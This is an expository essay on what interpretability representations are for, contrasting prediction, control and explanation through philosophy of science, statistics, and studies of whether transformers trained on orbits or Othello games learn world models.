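# Prediction, control and explanation: what interpretability representations are for

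## Prediction, control and explanation: three aims

Interpretability is the field of artificial intelligence (AI) research that tries to describe what an AI system is doing in terms people can understand. As in other sciences, much of the work involves building representations. A representation is a simplified stand-in for a system or its inner state, such as an equation, a list of features, a direction in the space of numbers that a neural network computes, or a diagram of which parts feed into which. The system is usually too large or complicated to think about directly, so people study the representation and hope that what they learn also applies to the system.

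How much has to carry over depends on what the stand-in is for. Prediction means stating what a system will do in cases nobody has yet observed. Control means changing what a system does by acting on it in a chosen way. Explanation means saying why a system does what it does, in a way that also lets people work out what would have happened if things had been different. A hospital manager might want to predict which patients will be back within a month, reduce the number who come back, or understand why they do. The number of a patient's past admissions may be a good predictor of who will return, but editing that number in the records would not reduce returns, and the manager still wouldn't know why patients come back.

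Each aim has its own test. A prediction succeeds if it matches what happens, which is usually checked by scoring it on cases the builder set aside. The score does not depend on whether the reasoning behind the prediction was sound. An attempt at control succeeds if the change shifts the behaviour as intended, compared with leaving the system alone, without doing too much other damage. The person making the change need not know why it works. Explanation is harder to check. The account must be true, it must identify things the outcome really depends on, and what it implies about altered conditions must hold when somebody alters them. A persuasive account accompanied by excellent forecasts can still fail all three requirements.

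### One logic for explanation and prediction

In the mid-twentieth century, a leading view in the philosophy of science gave much less weight to the difference between prediction and explanation. Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, gave the classic statement of this view. On their account, to explain an event is to deduce a description of it from general laws and the particular conditions at the time. Their opening example is a mercury thermometer plunged into hot water. The mercury column drops briefly and then rises. The glass warms and expands first, which gives the mercury more room; then the heat reaches the mercury, which expands much more than glass. The drop and the rise follow logically from the laws of thermal expansion and the facts about this thermometer. Hempel and Oppenheim required that the deduction be valid, that it need the laws, and that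 the premises be testable and true. Philosophers call this the deductive-nomological model ("nomological" means "relating to laws").

A person who knows the laws and the conditions before an event can use the same deduction to predict it. Hempel and Oppenheim concluded in 1948 that explanation and prediction share one logical form and differ only in what people know at the time, a claim now known as the symmetry thesis. On their view, an explanation is therefore fully adequate only if someone who considered its premises in time could have used them to predict the event. A burst tyre does not by itself explain why a speeding car turned over, because nobody could have predicted the accident from the tyre alone. They also connected explanation to control, since the predictive force of explanations lets people anticipate new events and, to some extent, control their surroundings.

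In *The Second Decade (1958-67)*, his history of the debate, Salmon points out that the symmetry thesis consists of two claims. The first is that every explanation of this kind could have been a prediction. The second is that every nonstatistical prediction of this kind is an explanation, and philosophers soon raised several now-standard counterexamples to it.

Suppose a storm always follows a sharp fall in a working barometer's reading. From that law and a sharp fall today, we can deduce that a storm will follow. The fall predicts the storm but does not explain it, because atmospheric conditions cause both. Now suppose a 10-metre flagpole stands on flat ground with the sun 45 degrees above the horizon. From the pole's height, the sun's angle and the fact that light travels in straight lines, we can deduce that the shadow is 10 metres long, and this seems to explain the shadow's length. From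 the shadow's length, the angle and the same law, we can just as validly deduce that the pole is 10 metres tall. This is a useful way to measure the pole, but it does not explain why the pole has that height.

A sound deduction can also predict an outcome from irrelevant facts, without explaining it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* repeats Salmon's example of John Jones, a man who regularly takes birth control pills. No man who takes them regularly gets pregnant, so it follows that Jones will not get pregnant. The prediction is safe, but the pills are not the reason he doesn't get pregnant.

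The claim that every explanation could have been a prediction has held up better, though it has critics too. Suppose a patient takes penicillin for a strep infection, and her strain is one that penicillin can kill, but such patients have only a 0.2 chance of recovering quickly. If she does recover quickly, Salmon thought, the treatment and the strain explain it, even though a sensible forecaster would have predicted that she wouldn't. Michael Scriven gave the example of a knee that hits a desk and tips over an inkwell. The knock explains the spill, and the explanation includes no law. Hempel replied that anyone who says the knock caused the spill tacitly claims that some law connects knocks and spills. Philosophers still disagree about whether the 1948 account needs one more condition or was wrong from the start. The barometer example is enough for judging representations, because in it a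 perfectly reliable prediction explains nothing.

### Explanation as answers to what-if questions

The barometer lacks a causal connection to the storm. The philosopher James Woodward based his account of explanation on that kind of connection, which he defined in terms of interventions. An intervention is a deliberate change to one part of a system, made to see what follows. If it changes the outcome, it must do so only through that part. A well-run randomised experiment is the standard example. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* says that, on this view, C causes E if some possible intervention on C would change E or its probability. An explanation then needs the actual value of C and a true causal generalisation linking C to E. Together these must yield the actual value of E and show how E would have differed for other values of C.

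Hitchcock and Woodward call the questions that such an explanation answers "what-if-things-had-been-different questions". For example, the electric field around a long, straight, evenly charged wire has strength $\lambda / 2\pi r\epsilon_0$, where $\lambda$ is the charge per unit of length, $r$ is the distance from the wire and $\epsilon_0$ is a constant. Coulomb's law, applied to the shape of the wire, yields this formula. It also yields the field the wire would have had if someone had bent it into a loop or flattened it into a sheet. The explanation leaves out the wire's colour because repainting the wire would not change the field.

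The account quickly handles the old counterexamples. Pushing the barometer's needle down by hand does not bring a storm. Sawing two metres off the flagpole shortens its shadow to eight metres, but shortening the shadow with a second lamp does not change the pole's height. Jones still does not get pregnant when his pills are taken away.

It also makes explanation a matter of degree. Woodward (1997) emphasized relationships that are invariant, meaning that they stay the same while other things change. Hooke's law says that a spring's pull grows in proportion to how far it is stretched. This holds over some range of stretching and fails once the spring breaks. Newton's law of gravitation holds over a far wider range. Both laws explain, but we can use the law of gravitation to answer more what-if questions.

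Explanation is therefore very close to control. Somebody who knows how E responds to interventions on C knows to change C in order to change E, and roughly by how much. But either explanation or control is possible without the other.

There can be explanation with no prospect of control. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* stresses that an intervention, in this technical sense, has no essential connection with human action; it is just a causal process of the right kind. The moon explains the tides, and nobody is going to move the moon. (Sailors, for their part, could predict the tides from the moon long before Newton supplied the causal connection.)

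Control is also possible with very little explanation. A randomised trial may show that a drug brings about recovery without showing how. On Woodward's view, such a trial supports a thin explanation, since it answers one what-if question by showing that fewer patients would have recovered without the drug. Philosophers who think explanation means describing a mechanism want more. Carl Craver regards even the Hodgkin–Huxley model of the nerve impulse as only a sketch of a mechanism, because it included channels opening and closing in the cell membrane but not the molecular machinery that opens and closes them. Others answer that leaving out detail can improve an explanation.

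Control can succeed for reasons other than the ones people give. Imagine a doctor who gives patients a pill, sees them improve and credits the chemistry, when the attention was what helped. Giving the pill made patients feel better, but it was not a clean intervention on the chemistry, so their improvement is poor evidence for the doctor's explanation. Anyone who acts on a complicated system and gets the desired result faces the same doubt about what the action changed.

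Laura Franklin-Hall and Brad Weslake have raised an objection to Woodward's account that matters for AI in particular. They argue that if a better explanation is one that answers more what-if questions, the most detailed description will always be the best explanation. A complete list of a neural network's weights (the numbers set during training) would let someone with enough computing power answer any what-if question about that network, but few people would feel they understood it any better. So at least when the explanation is for human beings, a limit on size and a choice of vocabulary have to come from outside the theory of causation.

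### Pearl's causal ladder

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist, sorts questions of these kinds into three levels: association, intervention and counterfactuals (*Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, 2018).

Association concerns which things tend to occur together. For example, customers who buy toothpaste are more likely to buy floss, and a shop can learn this from its sales records. The relevant quantity is $P(y \mid x)$, the probability of $y$ given that we have observed $x$.

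Intervention is about what happens if somebody changes something, such as how much a shop would sell if it doubled the price. Pearl writes $P(y \mid do(x))$, where "do" marks that somebody set $x$ to its value instead of finding it there. Old sales records are not enough to answer the shop's question, because past prices were high for some reason, perhaps a shortage, and customers may have been responding to the shortage as well as the price.

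Counterfactuals are about a particular case that has already happened. For example, if someone took an aspirin and their headache went away, would it have gone away without the aspirin? The notation is $P(y_x \mid x', y')$, the probability that $y$ would have occurred if $x$ had occurred, given that $x'$ and $y'$ actually occurred.

A person who can answer counterfactual questions about a system can answer the interventional ones, and from those the associational ones, but the reverse is not true. Passive observation, however extensive, cannot establish the effect of an intervention without causal assumptions from outside the data. Even a well-run clinical trial does not settle whether a particular patient's headache would have passed without the aspirin, because nobody can give her the same headache again and withhold the pill.

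The three aims match the rungs of Pearl's ladder of causation fairly well. Prediction needs only association, as long as nobody interferes with the system in a new way. Control requires knowing what interventions would do. Pearl places the question "Why?" on the counterfactual rung, which fits explanations of single events, but a Woodward-style explanation of a general pattern can rely on interventions alone.

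Neural networks are in one respect much easier to study than patients, because a researcher can rerun a network on the same input with a single internal number changed and see what comes out. That is roughly the experiment that nobody can do with the headache. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) applies the ladder to this kind of research. If certain activations (the numbers a network computes internally for a given input) tend to accompany a chatbot's refusals, that is association. The claim that a particular change would have caused a refusal on this very run is counterfactual and needs stronger evidence. The paper also raises the problem of identifiability, which the ladder does not remove. The evidence may fit several answers equally well instead of singling one out.

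### When the wrong model predicts better

Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, draws the same distinction in statistics. Explanatory modelling uses statistical models to test causal explanations, while predictive modelling uses a model or algorithm to predict new observations. She complained that whole disciplines did the first and assumed they had also done the second. She and a colleague searched 1,072 papers from two leading information systems journals and found 52 empirical papers with predictive claims, seven of which included proper predictive modelling or testing. A common mistake was to report how well a model fitted the data used to build it and call that predictive power.

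The reason a good explanatory model can predict badly, and the other way round, shows up in the standard formula for expected squared error. For a new case with predictor values $x$, a model $\hat f$ has

$$E\{Y-\hat f(x)\}^2 = \mathrm{Var}(Y) + \mathrm{Bias}^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\hat f(x)).$$

The variance of $Y$ is noise that would remain even if someone knew the true model and its exact coefficients. Bias is the systematic error that comes from giving the model the wrong form. The variance of $\hat f(x)$ comes from estimating the model from a limited sample, since another sample would have given a different estimate. Someone who wants to explain tries to reduce bias, because a biased model misdescribes the causes. Someone who wants to predict tries to reduce the total error, and will accept some bias if doing so reduces variance by more.

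A small example shows the trade. Suppose that the true causal story is

$$y = 0.5\,x_1 + 0.2\,x_2 + \text{noise},$$

where the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and the two predictors each have mean 0, standard deviation 1 and a correlation of 0.8 with one another. Changing $x_1$ does nothing to $x_2$. An analyst has 50 observations and can fit either the correct model, with both predictors, or a wrong one that leaves $x_2$ out.

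Leaving out $x_2$ introduces only a small bias, because $x_1$ can reproduce most of its variance. The share that $x_1$ cannot reproduce is $1 - 0.8^2 = 0.36$. Multiplying this by the square of the missing coefficient, 0.04, gives an average squared bias of 0.0144. The analyst also has one fewer coefficient to estimate. Averaged over the sampled points, each estimated coefficient adds the noise variance divided by the number of observations, 1/50 or 0.02, to the variance of the predictions.

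| | Both predictors | $x_1$ only |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | 1.0000 | 1.0000 |
| Squared bias | 0.0000 | 0.0144 |
| Variance from estimation | 0.0400 | 0.0200 |
| Expected squared error | 1.0400 | 1.0344 |
| Average coefficient on $x_1$ | 0.50 | 0.66 |

So the wrong model predicts better, by a margin of about half of one per cent that depends on the sample size. Shmueli gives a general condition for such cases, which here reduces to $1 > n \times 0.0144$. With 50 observations the right-hand side is 0.72, so the condition holds. Above about 70 observations it fails, and the correct model predicts better. Shmueli notes that, more generally, leaving out a real cause tends to help prediction when the data are noisy, the sample is small, the omitted effect is weak, or the predictors are highly correlated.

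Suppose the analyst wants to change $y$ by raising $x_1$ one unit while holding $x_2$ fixed. The true effect is 0.5. The wrong model's coefficient is on average $0.5 + 0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.66$, so anyone who relies on it will expect about a third more change than they get. With 50 observations, the correct model's estimate is less precise (its standard error is about 0.24, against 0.14 for the wrong model's), but it is centered on the true effect. More data will bring the correct model's estimate closer to 0.5 and the wrong model's closer to 0.66.

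The figure of 0.66 is correct as a measure of association. On average, $y$ is 0.66 higher among cases that happen to have $x_1$ one unit higher, and those cases tend to have a higher $x_2$ as well. Raising $x_1$ alone produces cases that are rare in the data. For a case with $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = -1$, the wrong model's squared bias is about 0.13, nine times its average over the sample.

The analyst cannot detect any of this from the data. If $x_1$ did affect $x_2$, so that raising $x_1$ by one unit raised $x_2$ by 0.8, then 0.66 would be the correct total effect and the model without $x_2$ would be the better guide to action. The 50 observations could be exactly the same in either case. Pearl makes this point about his own three-variable example, where no data could contradict his assumptions about which variable affects which, so the answer has to rest on those assumptions alone.

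Shmueli recommends treating explanatory power and predictive accuracy as two separate dimensions and reporting where a model stands on each. She notes that sailors long navigated by Ptolemaic astronomy, which has high predictive accuracy but very low explanatory power.

### Explaining a model and explaining the world

The coefficient of 0.66 is misleading about the world, but it describes the fitted model accurately, because raising $x_1$ by one unit raises the model's output by 0.66. Someone who asks for an explanation may therefore want to know why the trained model gave this output, or why the thing happened in the part of the world that its data describe.

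In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) retells a medical case from Caruana and colleagues. A model trained on hospital records to predict the risk of death from pneumonia gave patients with asthma a lower risk. This was accurate for the patients in the records. Those with asthma did die less often, because the hospital treated them more aggressively.

One explanation of the model's output is that it scored this patient as low-risk partly because her record includes asthma, and that without the asthma her risk score would have been higher. This is true, and anyone can check it by changing the entry and running the model again. A feature attribution, which scores how much each input contributed to a prediction, is an explanation of this kind. Read as a claim about patients, though, the same explanation suggests that asthma protects people from dying of pneumonia. If a hospital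 used the model's risk scores to decide whom to treat first, patients with asthma would get less of the care that had kept them alive, and the predictions would stop being accurate.

Simple models have this problem too. Lipton points out that in a linear model the weight linking vaccination to the risk of flu may be positive or negative, depending on whether the inputs also include old age, infancy or a weak immune system. Each weight correctly describes its own model, but at most one of them can be the effect of the vaccine.

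### What interpretability research studies

The target of most interpretability research is the model. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) describes interpretability as explaining what AI systems are doing in terms a human can understand, and he classifies it by what researchers examine. Behavioural interpretability uses only inputs and outputs, while mechanistic interpretability examines the system's internal activations. Some mechanistic work studies algorithms, often in the form of circuits, which are subsets of a network's parts that carry out a particular behaviour. Other mechanistic work studies what the activations represent, usually in terms of features, which are patterns of activity associated with something people recognise, such as cats or the Golden Gate Bridge. Researchers train small classifiers called probes to detect such things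 from the activations, and they change the model's behaviour by adding chosen directions to the activations, which is called steering.

Chalmers thinks a list of active features leaves out a good deal. The concepts "kill" and "humans" would be active both in a system representing the instruction to kill humans and in one representing the instruction not to. Someone who knows only which features are active may be able to predict the topic of the next sentence without knowing the system's goal.

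His definition puts explanation at the centre, but people have wanted interpretability for other reasons too. Lipton reviewed the literature on supervised learning (models that learn from labelled examples) and found the stated motives "diverse and occasionally discordant". Some researchers wanted to be able to trust a model. Lipton observed that if trust means confidence that a model performs well, a sufficiently accurate model should already be trustworthy without being interpretable. Some wanted clues to causes in the world, which a model that learns only associations cannot guarantee. Others wanted assurance that a model would keep working when conditions changed, useful information for a human decision-maker, or grounds for contesting an unfair decision. In all these cases, Lipton thought, people ask for an interpretation because the score that a model is trained to maximise leaves out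 something they care about.

These wishes require different kinds of information. A doctor may find it useful for a system to point to similar past cases, even if it doesn't show how the model reached its diagnosis. Someone contesting a refused loan needs the actual grounds of the refusal, in a form that could be shown to be false. *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Broniatowski, 2021), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives the two needs separate names, "interpretation" and "explanation". When a car's "check engine" light comes on, the explanation is that the car's software detected an irregular flow of fuel. The interpretation, which is all that most drivers want, is that the car needs a mechanic.

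Lipton wrote before large language models, and the methods have changed a great deal since, but researchers still mix the aims. According to *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, they often report purely associational evidence in the language of interventions and counterfactuals. The paper's examples include some of the best-known recent work on features and on refusal.

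## A model that predicts orbits without Newton's laws

In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found three laws of planetary motion. Each planet follows an ellipse with the sun at one focus, the line from the sun to the planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times, and planets farther from the sun take longer to orbit it. With these laws and a few sightings of Venus, an astronomer could predict Venus's position to within a small fraction of a degree. But the laws did not explain why orbits are ellipses, and they applied only to orbits.

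Isaac Newton's law of gravitation, published in 1687, did better on both counts. It gives the force between two bodies as

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are their masses, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. From this and his laws of motion Newton could derive Kepler's ellipses, and the same law covers moons, comets and tides. It also answers what-if questions. If the sun were four times as heavy, a planet on an orbit of the same size would go round in half the time, which nobody could have worked out from Kepler's laws alone.

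In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a neural network had taken a similar step. They studied foundation models, which learn from a large body of data, usually by predicting what comes next, and which people then adapt to other tasks. Many researchers hope that a network trained this way will acquire a world model, meaning an internal representation of the state and rules of the domain the data come from. Keyon Vafa said in MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* that the team was asking only whether AI had made this leap yet, not whether it ever could.

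### Good orbits, bad forces

The team simulated 10 million solar systems, each with up to ten planets and a sun between half and five times the mass of ours. They recorded each system as a sequence of positions at regular intervals. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins to turn the positions into tokens, the symbols from a fixed vocabulary that a language model reads and writes. They then trained a 109-million-weight transformer, the type of network behind most chatbots, to predict the next token.

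On systems kept out of training, the model's predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position ($R^2$ > 0.9999). Its squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a baseline that repeats the planet's last position when predicting one step ahead, and about 1,000 times smaller when predicting a hundred steps ahead.

Newton's laws imply that a planet's future path depends on its state, which consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The force on the planet is a simple function of the same state. So if the network based its forecasts on this state, it should need only a few examples to learn to predict forces. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the network (trained it further on a small new dataset) to output the force on each planet in our solar system, using 1% of the true values. It predicted the remaining values poorly.

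They then ran a larger version with 10,000 simulated systems of one sun and one planet, and had the network predict only the strength of the force. To make the task easier, they included two true values from every test system, so that only the distance varied within each system. They fed the network's predictions to symbolic regression software, which searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, and repeated the search on five random samples of points.

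| Sample | Formula for the force, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| 1 | $\left(\sin\left(\frac{1}{\sin(r-0.24)}\right)+1.45\right)\cdot\frac{1}{1/r+m_2}$ |
| 2 | $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$ |
| 3 | $\cos(\sin(0.48/m_1))$ |
| 4 | $\sin(r+8569.2+1/m_1)$ |
| 5 | $\cos(\cos(e^{m_2}))$ |

None of these resembles Newton's law, and three of them leave out distance. The researchers also gave the true states to a very simple method, which averages the two most similar known cases, and ran the same search on its answers. They got Newton's law from all five samples, so the data and the software were not at fault.

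Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer extrapolates as if it built a different law for each sample. But all five samples came from one fine-tuned network, and if its answers follow no simple formula, the software will find a different bad approximation for each sample. The table is therefore good evidence that the answers follow no single law, but weaker evidence that the network contains several.

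A smaller test used language models whose training text certainly included Newton's law. The team gave OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a planet's path with ten force values marked on it, without saying that the values were forces, and asked for the rest. Most of the answers were poor. The test covered only five solar systems, and much stronger models have since replaced all three, but it shows that a model can fail to apply a law from its training data to a problem where it fits.

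### The inductive bias probe

Forces are only one quantity, so Vafa and colleagues wanted a test that would work for any proposed world model. They started from the fact that many functions fit a few examples equally well, so the examples never determine how to answer in new cases. Every learner favours some of these functions, a tendency called its inductive bias. A network that has acquired a world model should favour functions of that model's state.

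They call their test an inductive bias probe. Unlike probes that read concepts off a network's activations, it doesn't examine the network's internals. Their simplest example is a walker on a line with five positions. The walker starts at position 1 and at each step moves left, moves right or stays put, but it cannot step off either end. The network is trained only on lists of moves, to predict the next move. The state is the walker's position, which is not included in the lists. For example, "right, right, left" and "right, stay" both end at position 2, while "right, right" ends at position 3.

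The researchers toss a coin for each position to give it a label of 0 or 1. Suppose positions 1 and 4 get 0 and the others get 1. They label 100 lists of moves accordingly, fine-tune a copy of the network on them, and record the labels it gives to other lists. Then they start again with new coin tosses and a fresh copy, 100 times in all. Across these runs they calculate two quantities. Writing $\phi(x)$ for the position where list $x$ ends and $\hat m(x)$ for the label that a fine-tuned copy gives it, they are

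$$\text{R-IB} = P\big(\hat m(x)=\hat m(x') \mid \phi(x)=\phi(x')\big),$$

$$\text{D-IB} = 1 - P\big(\hat m(x)=\hat m(x') \mid \phi(x)\neq\phi(x')\big).$$

R-IB measures whether the network gives the same answer to lists that end in the same place (respecting state), and D-IB measures whether it gives different answers to lists that end in different places (distinguishing states). A perfect learner would always give the same answer to "right, right, left" and "right, stay". Its labels for positions 2 and 3 would match only half the time, as the coin tosses do, so its D-IB would be 0.5. Vafa and colleagues rescale both measures so that a perfect score is 1 and an uninformative one is 0. Both are needed because a network that gives every list the same label has a perfect R-IB, and one that guesses at random has a high D-IB.

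The table gives their scores for two kinds of network, on the line and on the board game Othello. The LSTM is an older design that reads a sequence one step at a time and keeps a running summary. "Untrained" networks start from random weights and learn only the coin-toss labels.

| | Line, R-IB | Line, D-IB | Othello, R-IB | Othello, D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, untrained | 0.268 | 0.742 | 0.708 | 0.843 |
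| Transformer, trained on moves | 0.483 | 0.677 | 0.703 | 0.624 |
| LSTM, untrained | 0.456 | 0.718 | 0.438 | 0.681 |
| LSTM, trained on moves | 0.782 | 0.921 | 0.563 | 0.610 |

On the line, every trained network's top prediction was a legal move 100% of the time, yet the transformer's R-IB was less than half. This gap is less surprising given that staying put is legal everywhere, so a network that always predicted "stay" would also score 100%. R-IB scores fell as the researchers added positions to the line.

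An orbit's state varies continuously, so for planets the team measured how much the network's answers differed between orbits and compared this with how much they would differ for a learner that had the true state. The network often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states and different answers for orbits in nearly the same state.

### Enough of the board

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. A move is legal only if it traps some of the opponent's discs in a line, and those discs then change colour. Vafa and colleagues trained networks on 20 million games, each written as a list of the squares played. The transformer's top prediction was a legal move 99.9% of the time. But training did not change its R-IB, and it lowered its D-IB from 0.843 to 0.624, meaning the transformer became more likely to treat different boards as the same.

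The model was more likely to fail to distinguish two different boards when they allowed the same next moves. D-IB was 0.458 for pairs of different boards with the same legal moves and 0.625 for pairs with different legal moves. The team also fine-tuned a network to write out the whole board. It often got discs wrong, yet the legal moves on the board it wrote frequently matched those on the real board exactly. They describe this as recovering "enough of" the board to work out what comes next, which is all that the training rewarded.

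Some of their results are more favourable to the networks. They fine-tuned the transformer to predict which colour had more discs on the board. The network trained on moves was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for an untrained one, so learning to predict moves did help with a question about the board. Predicting coin-toss labels is also an odd task for Othello. Anyone comparing two boards that differ by one disc would probably expect them to have the same label, but that expectation lowers the D-IB score.

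Earlier experiments had given the best-known evidence that a network of this kind has an internal board. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts, researchers trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, only on moves and found that probes could read the full board from its activations. When they altered the activations to match a board with a disc changed, the network predicted moves that were legal on the altered board.

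The reading alone would have been weaker evidence, because much of the board can be inferred from the list of moves. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) measured this with a predictor that used who had placed each disc but ignored later colour changes. It correctly labelled 80% of squares as black, white or empty. A linear probe, which can only add up activations with fixed weights, got 74% on the same task. When the task was instead to label discs as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, the probe got 99% and the predictor 81%. The network therefore tracks colour changes, but relative to whose turn it is.

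Reading the board is still a different task from changing it. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) points out that a probe could read Othello-GPT's board from a single layer, but editing the board worked best when the researchers changed several layers, because the network builds up the board in some layers while already using it in others.

The edits show that Othello-GPT's internal board affects which moves it predicts. They do not show that a network would rely on the board when learning a new task, which is what Vafa and colleagues tested. A network could use an accurate board to list legal moves and still learn the new task from shortcuts.

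### Newton from two positions, Kepler from a hundred

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, first attributed the orbit transformer's failure to the 7,000 bins. Each bin is represented by a list of numbers that is random at the start of training, so the lists for neighbouring bins are initially unrelated. In the network that Vafa's team had released, the learned lists still encoded position imprecisely, and a linear probe could recover a bin's coordinate from them with an $R^2$ of only about 0.86. Newton's law depends on the distance between two bodies, which is hard to calculate from imprecise positions.

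Liu and colleagues replaced the bins with ordinary decimal coordinates. Small errors built up from one step to the next until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew away. To prevent this, they added random noise to the past positions during training, so the network learned to recover from slightly wrong inputs. Once they tuned the noise, decimal coordinates beat bins at every training set size they tried.

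Even so, the network did not learn Newton's law until Liu and colleagues changed how many past positions it received. They trained networks on contexts of different lengths and used linear probes to look for the strength and direction of the force, and for the shape of the orbit, including the lengths of the ellipse's two axes. With a context of two positions, the probes recovered the force at an $R^2$ of about 0.999 and the shape at about 0.9. With a hundred positions, they recovered the shape at about 0.998 and the force at about 0.9. Liu and colleagues call the two-position network Newtonian and the hundred-position network Keplerian.

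The equations of motion suggest why a short context has this effect. If no force acts on a planet, it repeats its last step exactly. A force bends the path, so for a short time step $\Delta t$,

$$\vec r_{\text{next}} \approx 2\,\vec r_{\text{now}} - \vec r_{\text{before}} + \vec a\,(\Delta t)^2,$$

where $\vec a$ is the acceleration, or the force divided by the planet's mass. A network that sees only two positions must work out something equivalent to $\vec a$ if it is to forecast well. A network that sees a hundred can fit an ellipse through them and continue the curve.

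The Keplerian network forecast more accurately, so choosing between the networks by forecasting accuracy would favor the one further from Newton's laws. An ellipse fitted through a hundred points averages out their noise, while a force calculated from two points carries their errors into the next step. The less explanatory model also predicted better in Shmueli's statistical example, where it left out a cause.

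Training on orbits alone also does little to push a network toward Newton's law. *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?* (2026) gives the extreme case of a single circular orbit, which perfectly fits either a force that weakens with the square of the distance or one that grows in proportion to distance. Ellipses of many sizes, like those in Vafa's data, can rule out the second force. But Vafa's team left out the pull of the planets on one another and calculated each path by solving Kepler's equation, so Kepler's laws could have predicted everything in their training data.

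### Weighing the two studies

Vafa and colleagues had already objected to the kind of evidence that Liu and colleagues rely on. A probe can show that a quantity is available in a network's activations, but when several are available, it cannot show which of them the network uses. Here, the probes recovered both force and orbit shape at 0.9 or better from both networks. Physics guarantees this overlap, because the position and velocity of a planet circling a known sun fix its ellipse, and the ellipse and the planet's position on it fix the force.

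The 0.999 figure is also easier to reach than it sounds. Rearranging the equation above gives the acceleration as a weighted sum of three positions, the two the network takes as input and the one it predicts. A linear probe calculates weighted sums, so it should find the force in almost any accurate two-position network that keeps those positions in its activations, whether or not the network calculates anything like an inverse-square law.

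Every sun in Liu's simulations also had the same mass, so two positions were enough, and the Newtonian network did not have to learn how force depends on mass. If the suns had different masses, as in Vafa's data, the same two positions could belong to a planet circling a light sun or a heavy one, and a third position would be needed to show how sharply the path bends. Liu and colleagues say that their probes reveal only implicit knowledge and work only for quantities that somebody already thought to look for. A stronger test would be to change the network's internal representation of the force and check whether the forecast orbit bends to match, as researchers did with the Othello board.

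A weakness of fine-tuning is that it changes the network it is supposed to measure. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, repeated the orbit experiment with and without fine-tuning. A linear probe on the untouched network gave forces that correlated with the true ones at 0.91, even for systems unlike those in training. A probe on the raw positions reached only 0.45, so much of the higher correlation came from the network's own processing. After fine-tuning on forces, the correlation fell to 0.05. Information about speed and distance had faded from the network's later layers, while information about mass survived. Internò and colleagues conclude that the fine-tuning test erased the physics it was meant to detect.

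They attribute this to narrow data, because every sun in their copy of the fine-tuning set had the same mass. That explanation fits Vafa's first force experiment, which used the planets of our own solar system, better than the second, which used thousands of systems with different suns and produced the table of odd formulas. A correlation of 0.91 shows that the network holds a good deal of information about force, but the probe's answers were still off by about 25% on average, a much larger error than in the network's forecasts of position.

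The experiments suggest that a transformer trained on long stretches of orbits holds rough information about forces, which a linear probe can extract, but that its forecasts don't depend on this information being exact. They also suggest that it doesn't use Newton's law when it learns a new task from a few examples. Vafa's evidence is more directly relevant to explanation, because Newton's laws, unlike Kepler's, carried over to new problems. Liu's experiment shows that the failure comes from a particular set-up, not from transformers in general, but it has not yet shown a network using Newton's law.

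### Understanding as compression

*From Observation to Insight* (Posner, Lei and Schölkopf, 2026) calls the orbit transformer the starkest example of the gap between prediction and explanation. Others doubt that there is such a gap. A long tradition in computer science treats understanding as describing a lot of data briefly, an idea the mathematician Gregory Chaitin put into the slogan "comprehension is compression". Anything we can predict doesn't have to be written down separately, so good prediction and short description go together. On this view, Kepler also understood the planets, but less deeply than Newton.

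Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *Why We Care About Understanding*, defend a careful version of this idea. Let $L(D)$ be the number of bits needed to write out some data $D$. A model $M$ compresses the data if

$$L(M) + L(D\mid M) < L(D),$$

where $L(M)$ is the length of the model itself and $L(D\mid M)$ is the length of whatever it leaves unpredicted. To understand a domain, they say, is to have a model of its structure that makes this kind of prediction and compression possible. The more compressed, accurate and widely applicable the model, the deeper the understanding.

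A simulated system with ten planets takes up about 2,000 coordinates in Vafa's data. Newton's law can regenerate them from 41 numbers, namely the mass of the sun and the starting position and velocity of each planet. Kepler's laws need about as many, so they compress these data as well as Newton's law does. Newton's law compresses better once $D$ also includes tides, comets and falling stones, which it covers with almost no additions. The compression view can therefore account for the contrast between Kepler and Newton by treating the ability to carry over to new problems as compression of a wider range of data.

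The transformer is much larger than either set of laws, but it also compresses its training data. At 16 bits each, its 109 million weights take up about 0.2 gigabytes, while the data take up about 32. Queloz and Beckmann use the term "opaque understanding" for high predictive power in a form too complicated for people to follow. They think we should expect it from systems under pressure only to predict. Human understanding takes a simpler form partly because people have to show one another that they understand, and to teach what they know.

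Freeborn (2026) reaches a similar position in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*. He argues that a system understands a property of a target if it has an internal model that tracks real regularities in the target and reliably supports predictions about that property. In his view, neural networks often meet this standard, but their understanding tends to be "fractured", spread over many pieces that each work locally instead of following from a few general principles. This description would fit a network that forecasts orbits almost perfectly but predicts forces inconsistently.

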